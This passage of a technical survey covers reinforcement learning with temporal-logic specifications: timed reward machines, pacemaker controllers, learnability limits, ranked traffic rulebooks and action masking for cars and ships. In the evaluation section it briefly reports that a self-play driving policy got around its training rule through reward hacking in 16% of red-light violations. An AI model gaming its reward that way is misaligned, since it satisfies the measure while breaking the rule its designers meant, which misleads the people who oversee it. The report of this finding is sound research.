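Writing a machine by hand is manageable for Example A but error-prone for a long formula. In *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai construct the machine from the formula automatically. The main difficulty is that one formula can have many deadlines running at once, which they solve with a memory list that has a row and a separate clock for each running deadline. The policy receives this list as part of its input.

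The machine begins with a total weight of 1. When a new deadline starts, half of the weight that triggered it moves to a new row, and the other half stays in place so that the machine can detect later triggers. The weight on a deadline continues to earn rewards if the robot meets the deadline, but permanently stops earning them if the robot misses it.

In one example, a robot must eventually settle between positions 3 and 5, meaning that from some point on, whenever it leaves this region, it must return within 1 time unit. To encourage a safety margin, the machine treats positions near the edge as partly outside. Position 3.1 counts as 60% inside, and a position exactly on the edge counts as 50%. The reward at each step is 0.1 times the weight that has no pending deadline and has not been lost.

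| Position | Time since last observation | Weight with no deadline | Weight on running deadlines | Weight on met deadlines | Weight on missed deadlines | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 (clock at 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 5.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 (clock at 0.9) and 0.2 (clock at 0) | 0.1 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 3.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

At position 3.1, 40% of the weight counts as outside, so half of that, 0.2, goes to a new deadline. At 5.0, half of this row's weight counts as back inside, and another deadline starts. At 3.8, the robot is well inside the region. The newer deadline's clock reads 0.3, so the robot has met that deadline. The older deadline's clock reads 1.2, so the 0.1 of weight still assigned to it is lost.

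The robot was inside the region at all three observations, so it did not break the rule. It still loses a tenth of every later reward for having been close to the edge.

In this example the discount factor is 0.9 while no weight is waiting or lost, so a reward of 0.1 at every step forever adds up to 1. Bozkurt and colleagues prove that a policy with an average return of 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1, because any missed deadline would reduce the return.

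A return below 1 is harder to interpret because some formulas require the policy to guess, for example, that it has reached the region and will stay there. A wrong guess can lower the return of a run that satisfies the formula. Bozkurt and colleagues therefore treat the return as a lower bound on the probability of satisfying the formula.

Splitting the weight has the opposite effect. Suppose a stricter formula requires the robot to meet every such deadline from the start of the run. The robot is clearly outside the region at the first two observations, 0.6 time units apart, and is back inside after another 0.6. It has missed the first deadline by 0.2 units, so the stricter formula is false. However, the policy loses only half of the weight and continues to earn half of the maximum reward. When several deadlines can run at once, engineers therefore need to measure the satisfaction rate directly.

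### Five robots and a 30-step deadline

Bozkurt and colleagues tested the method on simulations of a cart with a pole, three robot arms and a robot hand. They used one number from each simulation, a horizontal position, and rescaled it so that the same requirements suited all five. The untimed formula required the position to go above 3 and later below −3 while staying between −6 and 6. The timed formula also required the position to be back between −2 and 2 within 30 steps whenever it was above 3 or below −3.

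They compared two versions of their machine with two more general ways of giving a policy memory. One added the last 5, 50 or 500 positions to the policy's input, and the other used a recurrent neural network, which learns what to remember. They trained these baseline policies on the robustness score, calculated at every step. All the methods used PPO for 400,000 steps, with five training runs each.

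With the untimed formula, both versions of the machine quickly reached a satisfaction rate of 100%. The baselines did worse on every robot except one of the arms, where they were competitive. With the timed formula, the baselines got much worse, while both versions of the machine still reached or came close to 100%. Even the policies that received all 500 positions, which gave them enough information to work out the deadlines, did not match the machine.

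One version of the machine gave partial weight to positions near an edge, and the other treated each condition as true or false. The two versions satisfied the formula at similar rates, although the one with partial weights usually did so by a wider margin. The partial weights were therefore not the main reason for the machine's success.

The experiment does not show whether the memory or the reward made the difference, because the baselines lacked the machine's clocks and also trained on a different reward. A policy with the memory list as input and the robustness score as its reward would have separated the two effects. The experiments also used a single discount factor of 0.99 instead of the two that the theory prescribes, so the proof does not strictly cover them.

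The list is fixed at 50 rows in these tests. If it is full when a new deadline starts, the machine counts that deadline's weight as lost, even if the robot later meets the deadline. Bozkurt and colleagues consider some limit hard to avoid, because events at arbitrary times can require any number of clocks. They suggest removing settled rows and merging rows whose clocks are close together.

The wording of the formula affects how quickly the list fills up. If the formula for Example A leaves out "rise", a new deadline starts at every step while the pedestrian is in view. At fifty steps a second, a 2-second deadline could need about 100 rows at once, twice as many as the list had in these tests.

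### Pacemakers

Researchers have tested this kind of training on heart pacemakers, which have strict timing requirements. Dole and colleagues wrote the rules for a simple pacemaker in duration calculus. The device must deliver a pulse if the heart does not beat by itself within a set interval, but it must not deliver one early. A signal that arrives too soon after the previous beat, during the refractory period, does not count as a beat and restarts that period.

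The rules were converted into an automaton that gave a reward of 1 in its accepting states and 0 in all others. The learning algorithm was not given either interval and had to infer both from the rewards.

| Refractory period (time units) | Pacing interval (time units) | Combined states | Training runs | Probability of satisfying the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 120 | 100,000 | 100% |
| 3 | 8 | 270 | 100,000 | 100% |
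| 4 | 10 | 884 | 250,000 | 100% |
| 5 | 14 | 2,882 | 5 million | 100% |
| 6 | 16 | 4,360 | 10 million | 0% |

A model checker confirmed that a perfect policy existed in every case, but lengthening the pacing interval from 14 to 16 units turned complete success into complete failure, even with twice as many training runs. Dole and colleagues kept the intervals short to make the problem easier. A device that paces at 60 beats a minute and measures time in hundredths of a second would have to count to 100 between beats.

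In *Correct-by-Construction Reinforcement Learning of Cardiac Pacemakers from Duration Calculus Requirements*, Dole, Gupta and colleagues (2023) formalised published requirements for a more complex pacemaker that acts on two chambers of the heart. Some duration-calculus formulas add up separate stretches of time, so the automata needed stopwatches, which are clocks that can pause. The automata blocked any action that would break a timing rule (see the next section). The designers no longer had to use the reward to teach the rules, so they could use it for comfort.

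Their simulated patient's heart sped up and slowed down at random, and every third beat failed to reach the lower chambers. A standard pacemaker fills the gap at a fixed time, and patients can feel the difference. The researchers relaxed the rule on the timing of the pulse and rewarded the policy for matching the heart's own rhythm.

The policy learned to deliver the missing beat two time units after it was due. The reward included this delay to avoid pacing over a natural beat. When the heart was beating so fast that a pulse at that time would have broken the upper limit on heart rate, the pulse came one unit later. The policy also often tried to deliver a pulse immediately after a signal from the upper chambers, which the rules forbade. It had not fully learned the rules, but they held because the automata blocked these attempts. The heart model was simple, and the study involved no patients.

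### What training can guarantee

Some temporal-logic formulas cannot be learned even with unlimited computing power. Littman and colleagues illustrated this in 2017 with the requirement "stay in the good state for ever". An action that keeps the agent there with probability 1 at each step satisfies it, and one with probability 0.999999999 does not, but no fixed number of trials can reliably distinguish them.

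Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) turned this into a general theorem in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*. They considered algorithms guaranteed to learn a policy that is very probably close to the best one, after a number of trials that may depend on how many states and actions there are but not on the environment's unknown probabilities. They proved that this guarantee is possible for a formula in linear temporal logic only if a known, finite number of steps is always enough to determine whether the formula is true.

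Their proof uses pairs of environments that look almost identical. In one pair, the agent has two actions, and both usually leave it where it is. With a small probability p, one action leads to a goal and the other to a trap, but the agent doesn't know which is which. In N trials, its chance of seeing either event is at most

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If p is one in a billion and N is a million, that is about 0.1%. More trials don't solve the problem, because p could be even smaller. "Eventually reach the goal" and "never enter the trap" are both unlearnable in this sense. According to Yang and colleagues, Alur and colleagues proved a weaker version of the theorem at about the same time.

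The theorem does not apply to a deadline with a fixed start, because when time runs out it is known whether the deadline was met. Rare events also matter less over a limited period. Suppose one braking controller never fails and another fails once in a billion steps. Over a one-hour drive at ten steps a second, the second controller has a failure probability of about 0.004%, so choosing it by mistake adds very little risk.

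Example A still has this problem as written, because each 2-second deadline is bounded but the "always" in front of it is not. The designer can limit the "always" to a one-hour drive, and then 36,020 steps are enough to determine whether the formula holds. The limit also makes the requirement more realistic, since no test lasts forever. A later section covers how many test runs a safety claim needs.

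Littman and colleagues proposed a different remedy, in which each requirement has a small chance of expiring at every step. An "always" might then last for an hour on average. This needs no clock and makes the formula learnable, but it works poorly for deadlines. A deadline that lasts 20 steps on average has a 13% chance of lasting more than 40, so the car in Example A would sometimes have more than 4 seconds to stop. A designer could use random expiry for the outer "always" and an ordinary clock for the 2-second deadline.

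Assumptions about the environment can also restore the guarantee. For example, engineers might know that any possible event has a probability of at least one in ten thousand at each step. This assumption is plausible for a board game with dice, but it would be very hard to justify for traffic.

Many published methods train on a substitute for the formula. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) reviews methods that turn an LTL formula into an automaton with extra parameters. The best policy for the automaton is also the best for the formula only as the parameters approach a limit they can never reach. The translation can also be wrong. Researchers published what appears to be the first such method in 2014, and others found counterexamples to it in 2019.

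The 2023 paper also identifies a broad class of learnable objectives. Roughly, a run's score must be calculable to any desired accuracy from a long enough part of the run. An ordinary discounted reward qualifies because rewards in the distant future add almost nothing to the score.

A task that is learnable in this sense can still be impractical to train on, as happened with the time-limited Frozen Lake task.

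## Ordering conflicting rules and blocking forbidden actions

Two reasonable rules can conflict in traffic. Suppose a car cuts in close ahead while a van follows close behind. Example C requires the ego vehicle to restore the gap in front within a set time, so it must slow down, which brings the van closer. A consistency check before training may well miss this conflict, because the ego vehicle can obey both rules whenever the van stays farther back.

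Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) give two examples from real roads in *ScenicRules*. A Waymo car swerved left, almost into oncoming traffic, to avoid a scooter rider who had fallen in front of it. A Tesla drove into the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle, which Chang and colleagues interpret as putting passenger comfort above staying on the correct side of the road. The Tesla's maneuver is much harder to defend than the Waymo's, which few people would object to.

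### Weights against a fixed order

Suppose all three vehicles are travelling at 72 km/h. After the cut-in, the gap in front is 6 metres, and the ego vehicle has 3 seconds to widen it to 12. The van is 10 metres behind and should stay at least 8 metres away. Its driver takes 1 second to react and then brakes exactly as the ego vehicle did.

If the ego vehicle brakes steadily and restores the gap in t seconds, it slows by 12/t metres per second. The van slows by the same amount one second later, so it ends up 12/t metres closer. A designer using a weighted sum might penalise each second of lateness by 2 points and each metre that the van is too close by 3 points.

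| Time to restore the front gap | Seconds late | Final gap to the van | Metres too close | Weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 0 | 6 metres | 2 | 6 |
| 4 seconds | 1 | 7 metres | 1 | 5 |
| 6 seconds | 3 | 8 metres | 0 | 6 |

The weighted sum favours restoring the gap in 4 seconds, which misses the deadline. A rulebook that ranks the deadline above the gap to the van favours taking 3 seconds, because it uses the gap to the van only to choose between options that do equally well on the deadline.

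A penalty of 4 points per second of lateness would make the weighted sum choose 3 seconds as well. But if the van's driver takes 2 seconds to react, the gap to the van shrinks by twice as much and the three options' penalties become 18, 16 and 18 points, so the weighted sum chooses the late option again. The rulebook still chooses 3 seconds and has no weights to adjust.

A strict order can also produce dangerous behaviour. If the van's driver takes 3 seconds to react, restoring the front gap on time causes a rear-end crash, so the designer needs to rank a rule against collisions first. The highest-ranked option is then the earliest recovery that avoids a crash, which takes just over 3.6 seconds and leaves the van almost touching the ego vehicle. Waiting a little longer would be much safer, but the order puts lateness above the gap to the van, so no increase in that gap can justify a longer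 delay.

### What a rulebook contains

*Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) defines a rule as a function that scores how badly each run breaks the rule, with 0 for full compliance. Each rule can have its own measure. A collision rule might use the kinetic energy of the impact, and a deadline rule might use the number of seconds late.

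A designer can rank one rule above another, such as avoiding collisions above using the indicator correctly, give two rules equal rank, or leave two rules unranked relative to each other, such as protecting property and protecting animals. Run x is at least as good as run y if, for every rule that x breaks more badly than y does, x does better on some higher-ranked rule. When the runs differ only on unranked rules, the rulebook may not rank either above the other, in which case the designer needs another way to choose.

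Chang and colleagues formalised 19 driving rules, mostly in STL, and built rulebooks in which engineers can adapt the order of the rules to the driving context. They found that their rulebook agreed well with human judgements in a public dataset of driving trajectories. They also point out that several benchmarks, including nuPlan, on which CaRL did well, combine their measures in a weighted score with no explicit priorities.

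The measure chosen for each rule can change the result even if the order of the rules stays the same. For the rules on keeping clear of other vehicles, Chang and colleagues normally use the largest shortfall in distance during a run, but they also offer a version that adds up all the shortfalls. A car that is often slightly too close ranks above one that makes a single very close pass under the first measure, but can rank below it under the second.

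### Planning with an ordered list

As an earlier section explained, outside trivial cases no Markov reward can rank all policies by a strict order. Planning software avoids this difficulty by comparing a limited number of candidate manoeuvres just before the car acts. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner of this kind. It compares manoeuvres lexicographically, which means by the highest-ranked rule first, then by each lower-ranked rule in turn for as long as there is a tie.

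Exact comparison would make ties very rare. If one manoeuvre breaks the top two rules by 3.005 and 100 and another by 3.006 and 2, the first wins because of a difference of 0.001 on the top rule, even though it breaks the second rule far more. Halder and colleagues therefore sort violations of each rule into a small number of levels and treat violations in the same level as ties.

The levels also allow them to convert the ordered list into a single number. In their example, a broken-down car blocks the lane. Avoiding a collision ranks above making progress, which ranks above staying in lane. Collision has levels 0 and 1, progress 0 to 6, and lane keeping 0 to 3. The score is

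32 × collision + 4 × progress + lane.

| Manoeuvre | Collision | Progress | Lane | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass and return to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Pass without returning | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Pass, get further and do not return | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Stay in lane and make little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Collide | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

This is still a weighted sum, but the order of the rules and the number of levels determine the weights. The largest penalty for a lane violation is 3 points, less than the penalty for one level of progress. The largest combined penalty for progress and lane keeping is 27 points, less than the penalty for a collision. Using levels can also reverse the ranking that exact values would give. The third manoeuvre gets slightly further than the second, but both have the same progress level, so they are ranked by lane keeping.

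This score would not preserve the order if it were used as a penalty in reinforcement learning. Training averages scores over runs, so slightly better scores in most runs could outweigh an occasional crash.

Halder and colleagues also had to change the robustness score. The usual score depends on the worst moment, so a car already over the line gains nothing by returning early. Their version combines the size of a violation with how long it lasts. In a busy junction scenario, when they tried a score based only on time, the simulated car left the road and did not return.

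The planner was tested on 1,750 simulated traffic scenarios with 12 ordered rules. The car's speed and steering limits came first, then avoiding collisions, making way for ambulances and keeping safe distances. Comfort and arriving on schedule came last. The planner's version of R_G1, the German safe-distance rule, gives the car 2 seconds to restore a safe distance after another vehicle cuts in, instead of 3.

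The usual method optimises one rule at a time, and each result becomes a constraint on the next. It failed to find a solution in 51.3% of scenarios. In the rest, it found plans of nearly the same quality as the single-score method, but took 4.9 seconds on average, compared with 0.38. Even 0.38 seconds, on a powerful workstation, is too slow for the simulation's 0.2-second steps. The planner also assumed that other vehicles would keep a constant velocity.

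Because this planner breaks rules on purpose, Halder and colleagues recommend that a remote human operator or an automated check approve each rule-breaking manoeuvre. Without approval, the car would carry out a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision. A human would have very little time to decide, since each plan covers only 3 seconds.

### When the outcome is uncertain

A planner doesn't know what other people will do, and its own choice may influence them. A car that slows near a crossing, for example, makes it more likely that a pedestrian steps out. Wongpiromsarn therefore considers the range of possible outcomes for each planned manoeuvre and calculates a separate risk for each rule:

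violation = max(risk − tolerance, 0).

The designer can define risk as the average violation, the worst possible one, or the average of the worst 10% of outcomes, and can use a strict measure for collisions and a milder one for comfort. The rulebook then ranks the manoeuvres by these risks. Wongpiromsarn proves that the ranking has no cycles, such as A better than B, B better than C and C better than A.

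The tolerance keeps a high-ranked rule from overriding everything else for a tiny improvement. In the van example, a tolerance of half a second on the deadline would let the car take 3.5 seconds to restore the front gap and leave the van about 6.6 metres behind instead of 6.0. The method depends on a realistic model of how other road users respond. The paper illustrates the method with an example but doesn't test it on a road.

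Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Aware Autonomous Driving with Linear Temporal Logic Specifications*, argue for trading risks off against one another. They object to judging a policy by its probability of breaking a formula, because this treats mild and severe violations alike and can make a car react too early to distant dangers. Their measure is the expected total of

γᵗ × cost of the violation at step t,

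so severe violations count for more and distant ones for less. They tested it in three scenarios in CARLA and see it as closer to how people drive. It also brings back the problems of weights and discounting, since enough minor violations can outweigh a serious one.

### Who sets the order

Engineers can avoid some conflicts by writing exceptions into the rules. Manas and colleagues describe a system that forbids crossing a solid line except to pass a stalled vehicle carefully. When the car uses an exception to avoid an accident, the system logs the manoeuvre as legally permissible. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) similarly gives the ego vehicle right of way at a junction by default, but a higher-priority rule removes it at a red light.

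A car that acts under an exception to a rule has not broken that rule, while a rulebook allows the car to break a lower-ranked rule to satisfy a higher one. Auditors need to know which happened, because crossing a solid line is lawful under a legal exception but may be unlawful if the car crossed because a designer ranked progress above lane keeping.

The law determines part of the order in which rules take priority. *Cross-Border Legal Adaptation of Autonomous Vehicle Design* (2025) sorts traffic rules into four priority levels according to how binding they are. Its example is a British car adapted for the United States. The US rules the paper compares allow some turns at a red light that British rules prohibit. Manufacturers therefore need to review the order whenever they enter a new market.

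A driving system has to consider more than the law. According to Manas and colleagues, one rulebook proposal also includes liability, ethics and cultural norms. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) notes that United Nations test scenarios focus on outcomes that benefit everyone, such as avoiding a collision. These scenarios are less helpful when safety, efficiency and compliance conflict.

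Wongpiromsarn suggests that a regulator could write the rulebook for judging completed runs, and designers could add the risk measures used in planning. This division seems sensible, although the designers' tolerances could still change which rules the car breaks.

### Three ways to block an action

A fixed priority order determines which rule to break when rules conflict, but a trained policy may still break the wrong one. A separate check can prevent this by controlling which actions reach the steering and brakes. *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea* (Krasowski and Althoff, 2024) lists three approaches: masking, replacement and projection.

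In Example A, a car has 2 seconds to stop after detecting a pedestrian. Suppose it is travelling at 10 m/s, can brake at up to 8 m/s², and has coasted for 0.7 seconds, leaving 1.3 seconds. To meet the deadline, it must brake at 4 m/s² or more for the next 0.1 seconds. At 4 m/s², its speed falls to 9.6 m/s, and full braking can just stop it in the remaining 1.2 seconds.

With action masking, the policy can choose only from the permitted actions, in this case braking at 4 m/s² or more. With replacement, the policy chooses freely, but if it chooses 2 m/s², the check substitutes an action known to be safe, such as full braking. With projection, the check changes the forbidden action as little as possible, from 2 to 4 m/s².

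All three methods let the car coast for the first 0.75 seconds and then brake as hard as it can. They ensure that it meets the deadline but not that it stops comfortably, so the policy still has to learn from the reward to brake early.

They also depend on predicting the car's braking correctly. If a wet road limits braking to 5 m/s², a car that coasts for 0.75 seconds stops 2.75 seconds after detection. A check based on 5 m/s² from the start would require full braking immediately. Above 58 km/h, no action is permitted even on a dry road, so the check would have to limit the car's speed before any pedestrian appeared, or the car would need a fallback manoeuvre.

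Example B is easier because the check needs only a timer. It blocks sideways movement until the indicator has been on for 3 seconds. For Example C, the check has to predict what the other car will do, because the gap could shrink again if that car brakes.

Projection can handle a deadline by converting it into a position limit that changes at each step. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-aware Model Predictive Path Integral Control with Signal Temporal Logic*, give the example of a robot that starts at position −2 and must reach 0 or beyond within 5 steps. At step t, the robot must be at position t − 5 or beyond, so the limit reaches 0 at the deadline. The software adjusts any planned motion that would fall behind the limit.

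The wall is useful only if the robot can keep ahead of it. If the robot can move only half a unit per step, it could wait at −2 until step 3 without crossing the wall, but it would then have two steps to cover two units and could cover only one. A wall that starts at −2.5 and moves half a unit per step would make the robot leave in time.

Zhao and colleagues prove that the robot satisfies its formula if the software enforces the exact constraint and a permitted action always exists. Their fast version, which uses an approximation that the proof does not cover, performed well in four simulated Mars rover tasks and a drone simulation. Its formulas cannot contain "if … then" or place one time operator inside another, so it cannot handle Example A as written.

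### A ship that follows the collision rules

Krasowski and Althoff combined formal timing rules, a priority order and action masking in one trained controller. They worked with the international regulations for preventing collisions at sea, which usually require one of two ships on a collision course to give way by changing course and the other, the "stand-on" vessel, to keep its course and speed. If the ships meet head-on, both give way.

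The rule for a crossing ship has two deadlines. With shortened names for the predicates, the formula is

always( persistent_crossing → eventually[0,130] turn and eventually[60,200] not collision_course ).

Times are in seconds and come from a reaction time of 60 seconds and a manoeuvre time of 70 seconds, which the formula counts once in the first deadline and twice in the second. The reaction time is how long a human operator would need to decide whether the encounter will persist. "Persistent_crossing" is therefore true only if the encounter is about to begin and will last for 60 seconds, assuming both ships keep their course and speed. The rules for head-on meetings and overtaking have the same form.

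A last-minute emergency rule ranks highest, followed by the three give-way rules, which have equal priority, and then the stand-on rule. A statechart, a finite-state machine with states grouped into modes, tracks which rule applies. Its normal mode has one state for open water, one for standing on and three for giving way. Its emergency mode has a single state. Krasowski and Althoff proved that the statechart implements the ordered rules.

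The policy chooses one of 49 actions every 10 seconds. One is the emergency manoeuvre, and the others each combine an acceleration with a rate of turn. (The paper lists seven accelerations and seven turning rates, which would make 50 actions with the emergency manoeuvre.) In open water, the mask allows all the ordinary actions. When the vessel is the stand-on vessel, the mask allows only the action that keeps course and speed.

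When the ship must give way, software searches for manoeuvres that avoid the other ship and end off the collision course, on the assumption that the other ship keeps its course and speed. Each manoeuvre begins with a turn of at least 20 degrees within 40 seconds, so that the other crew can recognise it. If that turn isn't enough, the software adds further 40-second stages of turning, or of holding the new course at constant or increasing speed, up to a total of 200 seconds. The mask then allows only turns that begin one of these manoeuvres.

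The emergency check predicts more cautiously, by calculating every position the other ship could reach in the next 180 seconds, given limits on its speed and acceleration. If any of these positions overlaps the ego ship's path on its present course, the emergency controller takes over. Depending on where the other ship is, the controller steers behind it, turns 90 degrees or briefly accelerates.

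Krasowski and Althoff trained three kinds of policy with PPO. The plain policy got a penalty for collisions but no other information about the traffic rules. The rule-rewarded policy also got a penalty based on the other ship's distance, direction and speed. The masked policy had the same reward as the rule-rewarded one, but a mask limited it to permitted actions. They trained each kind ten times and tested it on 600 artificial encounters and 49 reconstructed from ship movements off the US coast. They also tested the first two kinds with the mask added after training.

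| Policy | Reached goal | Collided | Rule violations per run | Steps in emergency mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Artificial encounters** | | | | |
| Plain | 86.8% | 3.13% | 2.65 | – |
| Rule-rewarded | 90.7% | 2.85% | 2.24 | – |
| Plain, mask added later | 44.0% | 0% | 0 | 10.06% |
| Rule-rewarded, mask added later | 47.6% | 0% | 0 | 9.96% |
| Masked in training | 86.3% | 0% | 0 | 6.18% |
| **Recorded encounters** | | | | |
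| Plain | 83.1% | 0.41% | 0.75 | – |
| Rule-rewarded | 84.7% | 0.41% | 0.82 | – |
| Plain, mask added later | 78.3% | 0% | 0 | 2.35% |
| Rule-rewarded, mask added later | 82.4% | 0% | 0 | 1.84% |
| Masked in training | 78.2% | 0% | 0 | 2.98% |

The masked policy had no collisions or violations, even during training, when about 5% of the other policies' runs ended in a collision. In the artificial encounters, its runs averaged 647 seconds, compared with 544 for the rule-rewarded policy, and it reached the goal slightly less often.

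Adding the mask only after training roughly halved the success rate in the artificial encounters, probably because it led the policies into situations that were rare in training. The effect was much smaller in the recorded encounters, which were easier, and the three masked versions did not differ significantly in how often they reached the goal there.

The comparison is less informative about rewards because the rule-rewarded policy's extra penalty came from earlier research and was not based on the temporal-logic formulas or their deadlines. A policy trained on those formulas with a robustness score or a timed reward machine might have broken fewer rules. The violation figures also mix counts of time steps in which a stand-on vessel failed to keep its course and speed with counts of encounters in which the ship should have given way but didn't.

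### What the ship's guarantee assumes

The proof covers an encounter with one other ship on open sea, without fixed obstacles or special traffic lanes. It assumes that both ships have engines, that no collision rule applies at the start, and that the ego ship knows the other ship's exact position, direction and speed. It also assumes that the ego ship moves exactly as its mathematical model predicts. In practice, radar errors, wind and currents would break some of these assumptions.

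The proof also doesn't rule out collisions. The regulations require a ship in an emergency to minimise the risk but do not define what that means, so Krasowski and Althoff could not verify the emergency manoeuvre. No collisions occurred in their experiments, but in the artificial encounters the other ship kept an almost constant course and speed, so those tests included little of the erratic behaviour that the emergency mode is meant to handle.

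The time limits also need careful tuning, because if the ship recognises an encounter too late, an emergency can interrupt its give-way manoeuvre. Krasowski and Althoff tuned the limits by hand to avoid this. They leave for future work a proof that the ship can always satisfy the rules.

When three or more ships meet, the regulations can require a ship to keep its course for one vessel and turn for another, without specifying which duty comes first. A mask that enforced both duties would leave no permitted action. Engineers could choose an order themselves, but other crews would not know it. Krasowski and Althoff conclude that the regulations need extending before anyone can verify a controller for such encounters.

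### Checking actions on the road

*SanDRA* applies a similar check to cars, with a language model in place of a trained policy. The model ranks up to three driving actions, such as "decelerate and stay in lane". For each action, the software calculates which states the car could reach at every future step while obeying the action's formula and avoiding other vehicles. It rejects an action if no such states remain, and uses the highest-ranked action that passes. If none passes, the car follows a fail-safe plan that the software prepares in parallel.

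The calculation includes some states that the car can't reach, so an action that passes may not be drivable. The guarantee of safety over a longer period therefore depends on the fail-safe plan.

In one example, a car approaches a junction too close behind another. It cannot restore the distance that R_G1 requires without breaking a rule against braking abruptly for no reason. No action satisfies both rules, so the car brakes to a standstill. The formal version of the braking rule makes an exception for this conflict by accepting a fail-safe manoeuvre as a good reason to brake abruptly.

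The experimenters compared several versions with DiLu, an earlier driving system based on a language model. The figures below are for a busy four-lane motorway. Each version drove 30 runs of up to 30 steps, or 6 seconds.

| System | Runs without a collision | Steps that obeyed R_G1 | Distance travelled | Steps in fail-safe mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 53.3% | 12.1 | 94.8 m | – |
| Likely motion, no traffic rules | 73.3% | 17.5 | 93.7 m | 6.8% |
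| Likely motion, with traffic rules | 96.7% | 27.2 | 68.4 m | 25.0% |
| All possible motions, no traffic rules | 100% | 21.4 | 88.6 m | 7.4% |
| All possible motions, with traffic rules | 100% | 27.7 | 70.1 m | 26.9% |

"Likely motion" means the software assumed other cars would keep a constant velocity. Under that assumption, there was still a crash in one run out of 30, even with the traffic rules. Accounting for every motion the other cars could make eliminated the crashes and only slightly reduced the distance traveled.

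Adding the traffic rules reduced the car's performance much more. The car spent over a quarter of its steps in fail-safe mode and travelled about a fifth less far, partly because most runs began with it too close to the car in front, so it had to brake hard immediately. The formula for R_G1 printed in the paper omits the 3-second exemption after a cut-in, so a car that followed it exactly would also have to react to every cut-in as if the car itself were at fault.

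The check took 0.033 seconds on average, while the language model took 5.6 seconds in its large version and 0.67 in a small one. A conventional trained policy would choose its action far faster than either version, so the check would probably take up most of the computing time. An average of 0.033 seconds would fit within a control step at ten steps a second but not at fifty, where the car would have to keep using an earlier verified plan while the next check ran.

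## Judging whether the specification made the controller safer

Suppose a car trained on the formula for Example A meets the 2-second deadline in 98% of test runs, and an older car trained on a hand-written reward meets it in 90%. The improvement may come from the formula, a better algorithm, or more training, or the newer car may drive so slowly that stopping in time is easy. It could also hit more pedestrians than the older car, because Example A limits the time the car takes to stop but not the distance.

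### What a fair test needs

The cleanest comparison changes only the reward. Both policies use the same network and algorithm, train for the same number of steps and receive the same inputs. The inputs are easy to overlook. In the timed-machine benchmark described earlier, the policies without a machine lacked both its clocks and its rewards, so either omission could explain their poor results.

Many studies don't compare a formal specification with an ordinary hand-written reward. Meng and colleagues tested TGPO against other ways of training on STL, so we don't know whether a good hand-written reward would have matched them all. In their motorway simulation, Gómez Ruiz and colleagues compared different penalties within one reward machine but didn't test an ordinary driving reward.

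If the comparison includes a hand-written reward, that reward needs as much tuning as the formula. A team that tries forty versions of its formula's thresholds and weights should also try forty versions of the hand-written reward. *DriveMind* (2025), which describes a driving system built around vision-language models, includes several hand-written rewards as baselines. One of them only penalises collisions, and the policies trained on it learned to barely move. That baseline used DriveMind's own training settings, but settings that suit one reward may not suit another.

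The test should also count collisions and missed deadlines directly. A policy trained on a formula ought to do well on that formula, so a high satisfaction rate mainly confirms that training worked. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* shows what a separately written test can reveal. In training, the car lost points if it touched the stop line while the light was red. CARLA's test also penalises a car that has crossed the line but is not fully inside the junction when the light changes. The researchers suspect that this difference caused many of their policy's red-light violations. They classified another 16% as reward hacking, meaning that the policy had found a way around the training rule.

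Simulated results may not carry over to a physical machine. *RESET* (2026) checked robot programs in simulation and then ran them unchanged on real robots. A fixed-base robot succeeded in 73 of 80 trials (91%), close to its 97% in simulation. A Unitree G1 humanoid succeeded in only 13 of 40 (33%), compared with 84% in simulation, because its body shifts whenever its arms move and the programs did not correct for this. *RESET* tested programs rather than policies trained on formulas, but a trained policy can run into the same problem. Timing requirements are especially exposed, since real motors and sensors add delays that a simulator may leave out.

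The same researchers recreated the object layout of each real trial in simulation and ran the program again. The simulated outcome matched the real one in 95% of trials on the first robot and 90% on another. Engineers can use this comparison to judge how far to trust the rest of their simulated results.

### The German motorway study

Huang and colleagues set out to fix a weakness in motion planners. Their planner generates candidate paths covering the next 2 seconds, picks the best-scoring one, and plans again every half-second. Suppose the car approaches a no-overtaking sign while overtaking a long lorry. Every path complies with the rule for the next 2 seconds, so the car keeps overtaking. By the time the sign falls within the 2-second window, the car has no room to get back into the right-hand lane.

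Huang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make the planner account for events further ahead. Actor-critic methods normally train an actor network that chooses actions and a critic network that estimates the return from each state. They kept the critic and replaced the actor with the planner. The critic learned from a rule's robustness score, and the planner subtracted the critic's estimates from the cost of each path. A path therefore gets a higher cost if it leads to a position where violations usually follow, even if they would happen after the 2 seconds.

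The researchers trained a separate critic for each of three rules: R_G1, a rule against driving faster than the traffic to the left, and a new rule that the car must be in the rightmost lane when it passes a no-overtaking sign. They used 100 scenarios from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. The recordings contain no such signs, so they inserted one into each scenario at a random point.

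The robustness score did not work as a reward by itself. With no reward for arriving, the critic's estimate fell as the car neared its destination because fewer steps remained in which to earn reward. Huang and colleagues added a reward for progress and weighted it 8, against 10 for robustness. They had treated each rule separately to avoid choosing weights before training, but they still had to choose these two. They also ranked the rules, with R_G1 first, but training one critic per rule did not test that ranking.

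The main evidence is a set of heat maps that colour each position on the road by its score. With a sign at 300 metres, the ordinary planner's rule score starts to fall at 250 metres. The critic's estimate starts to fall at about 230 metres, and it falls earlier in the left lane than in the right, which is sensible because a car further to the left needs longer to get back.

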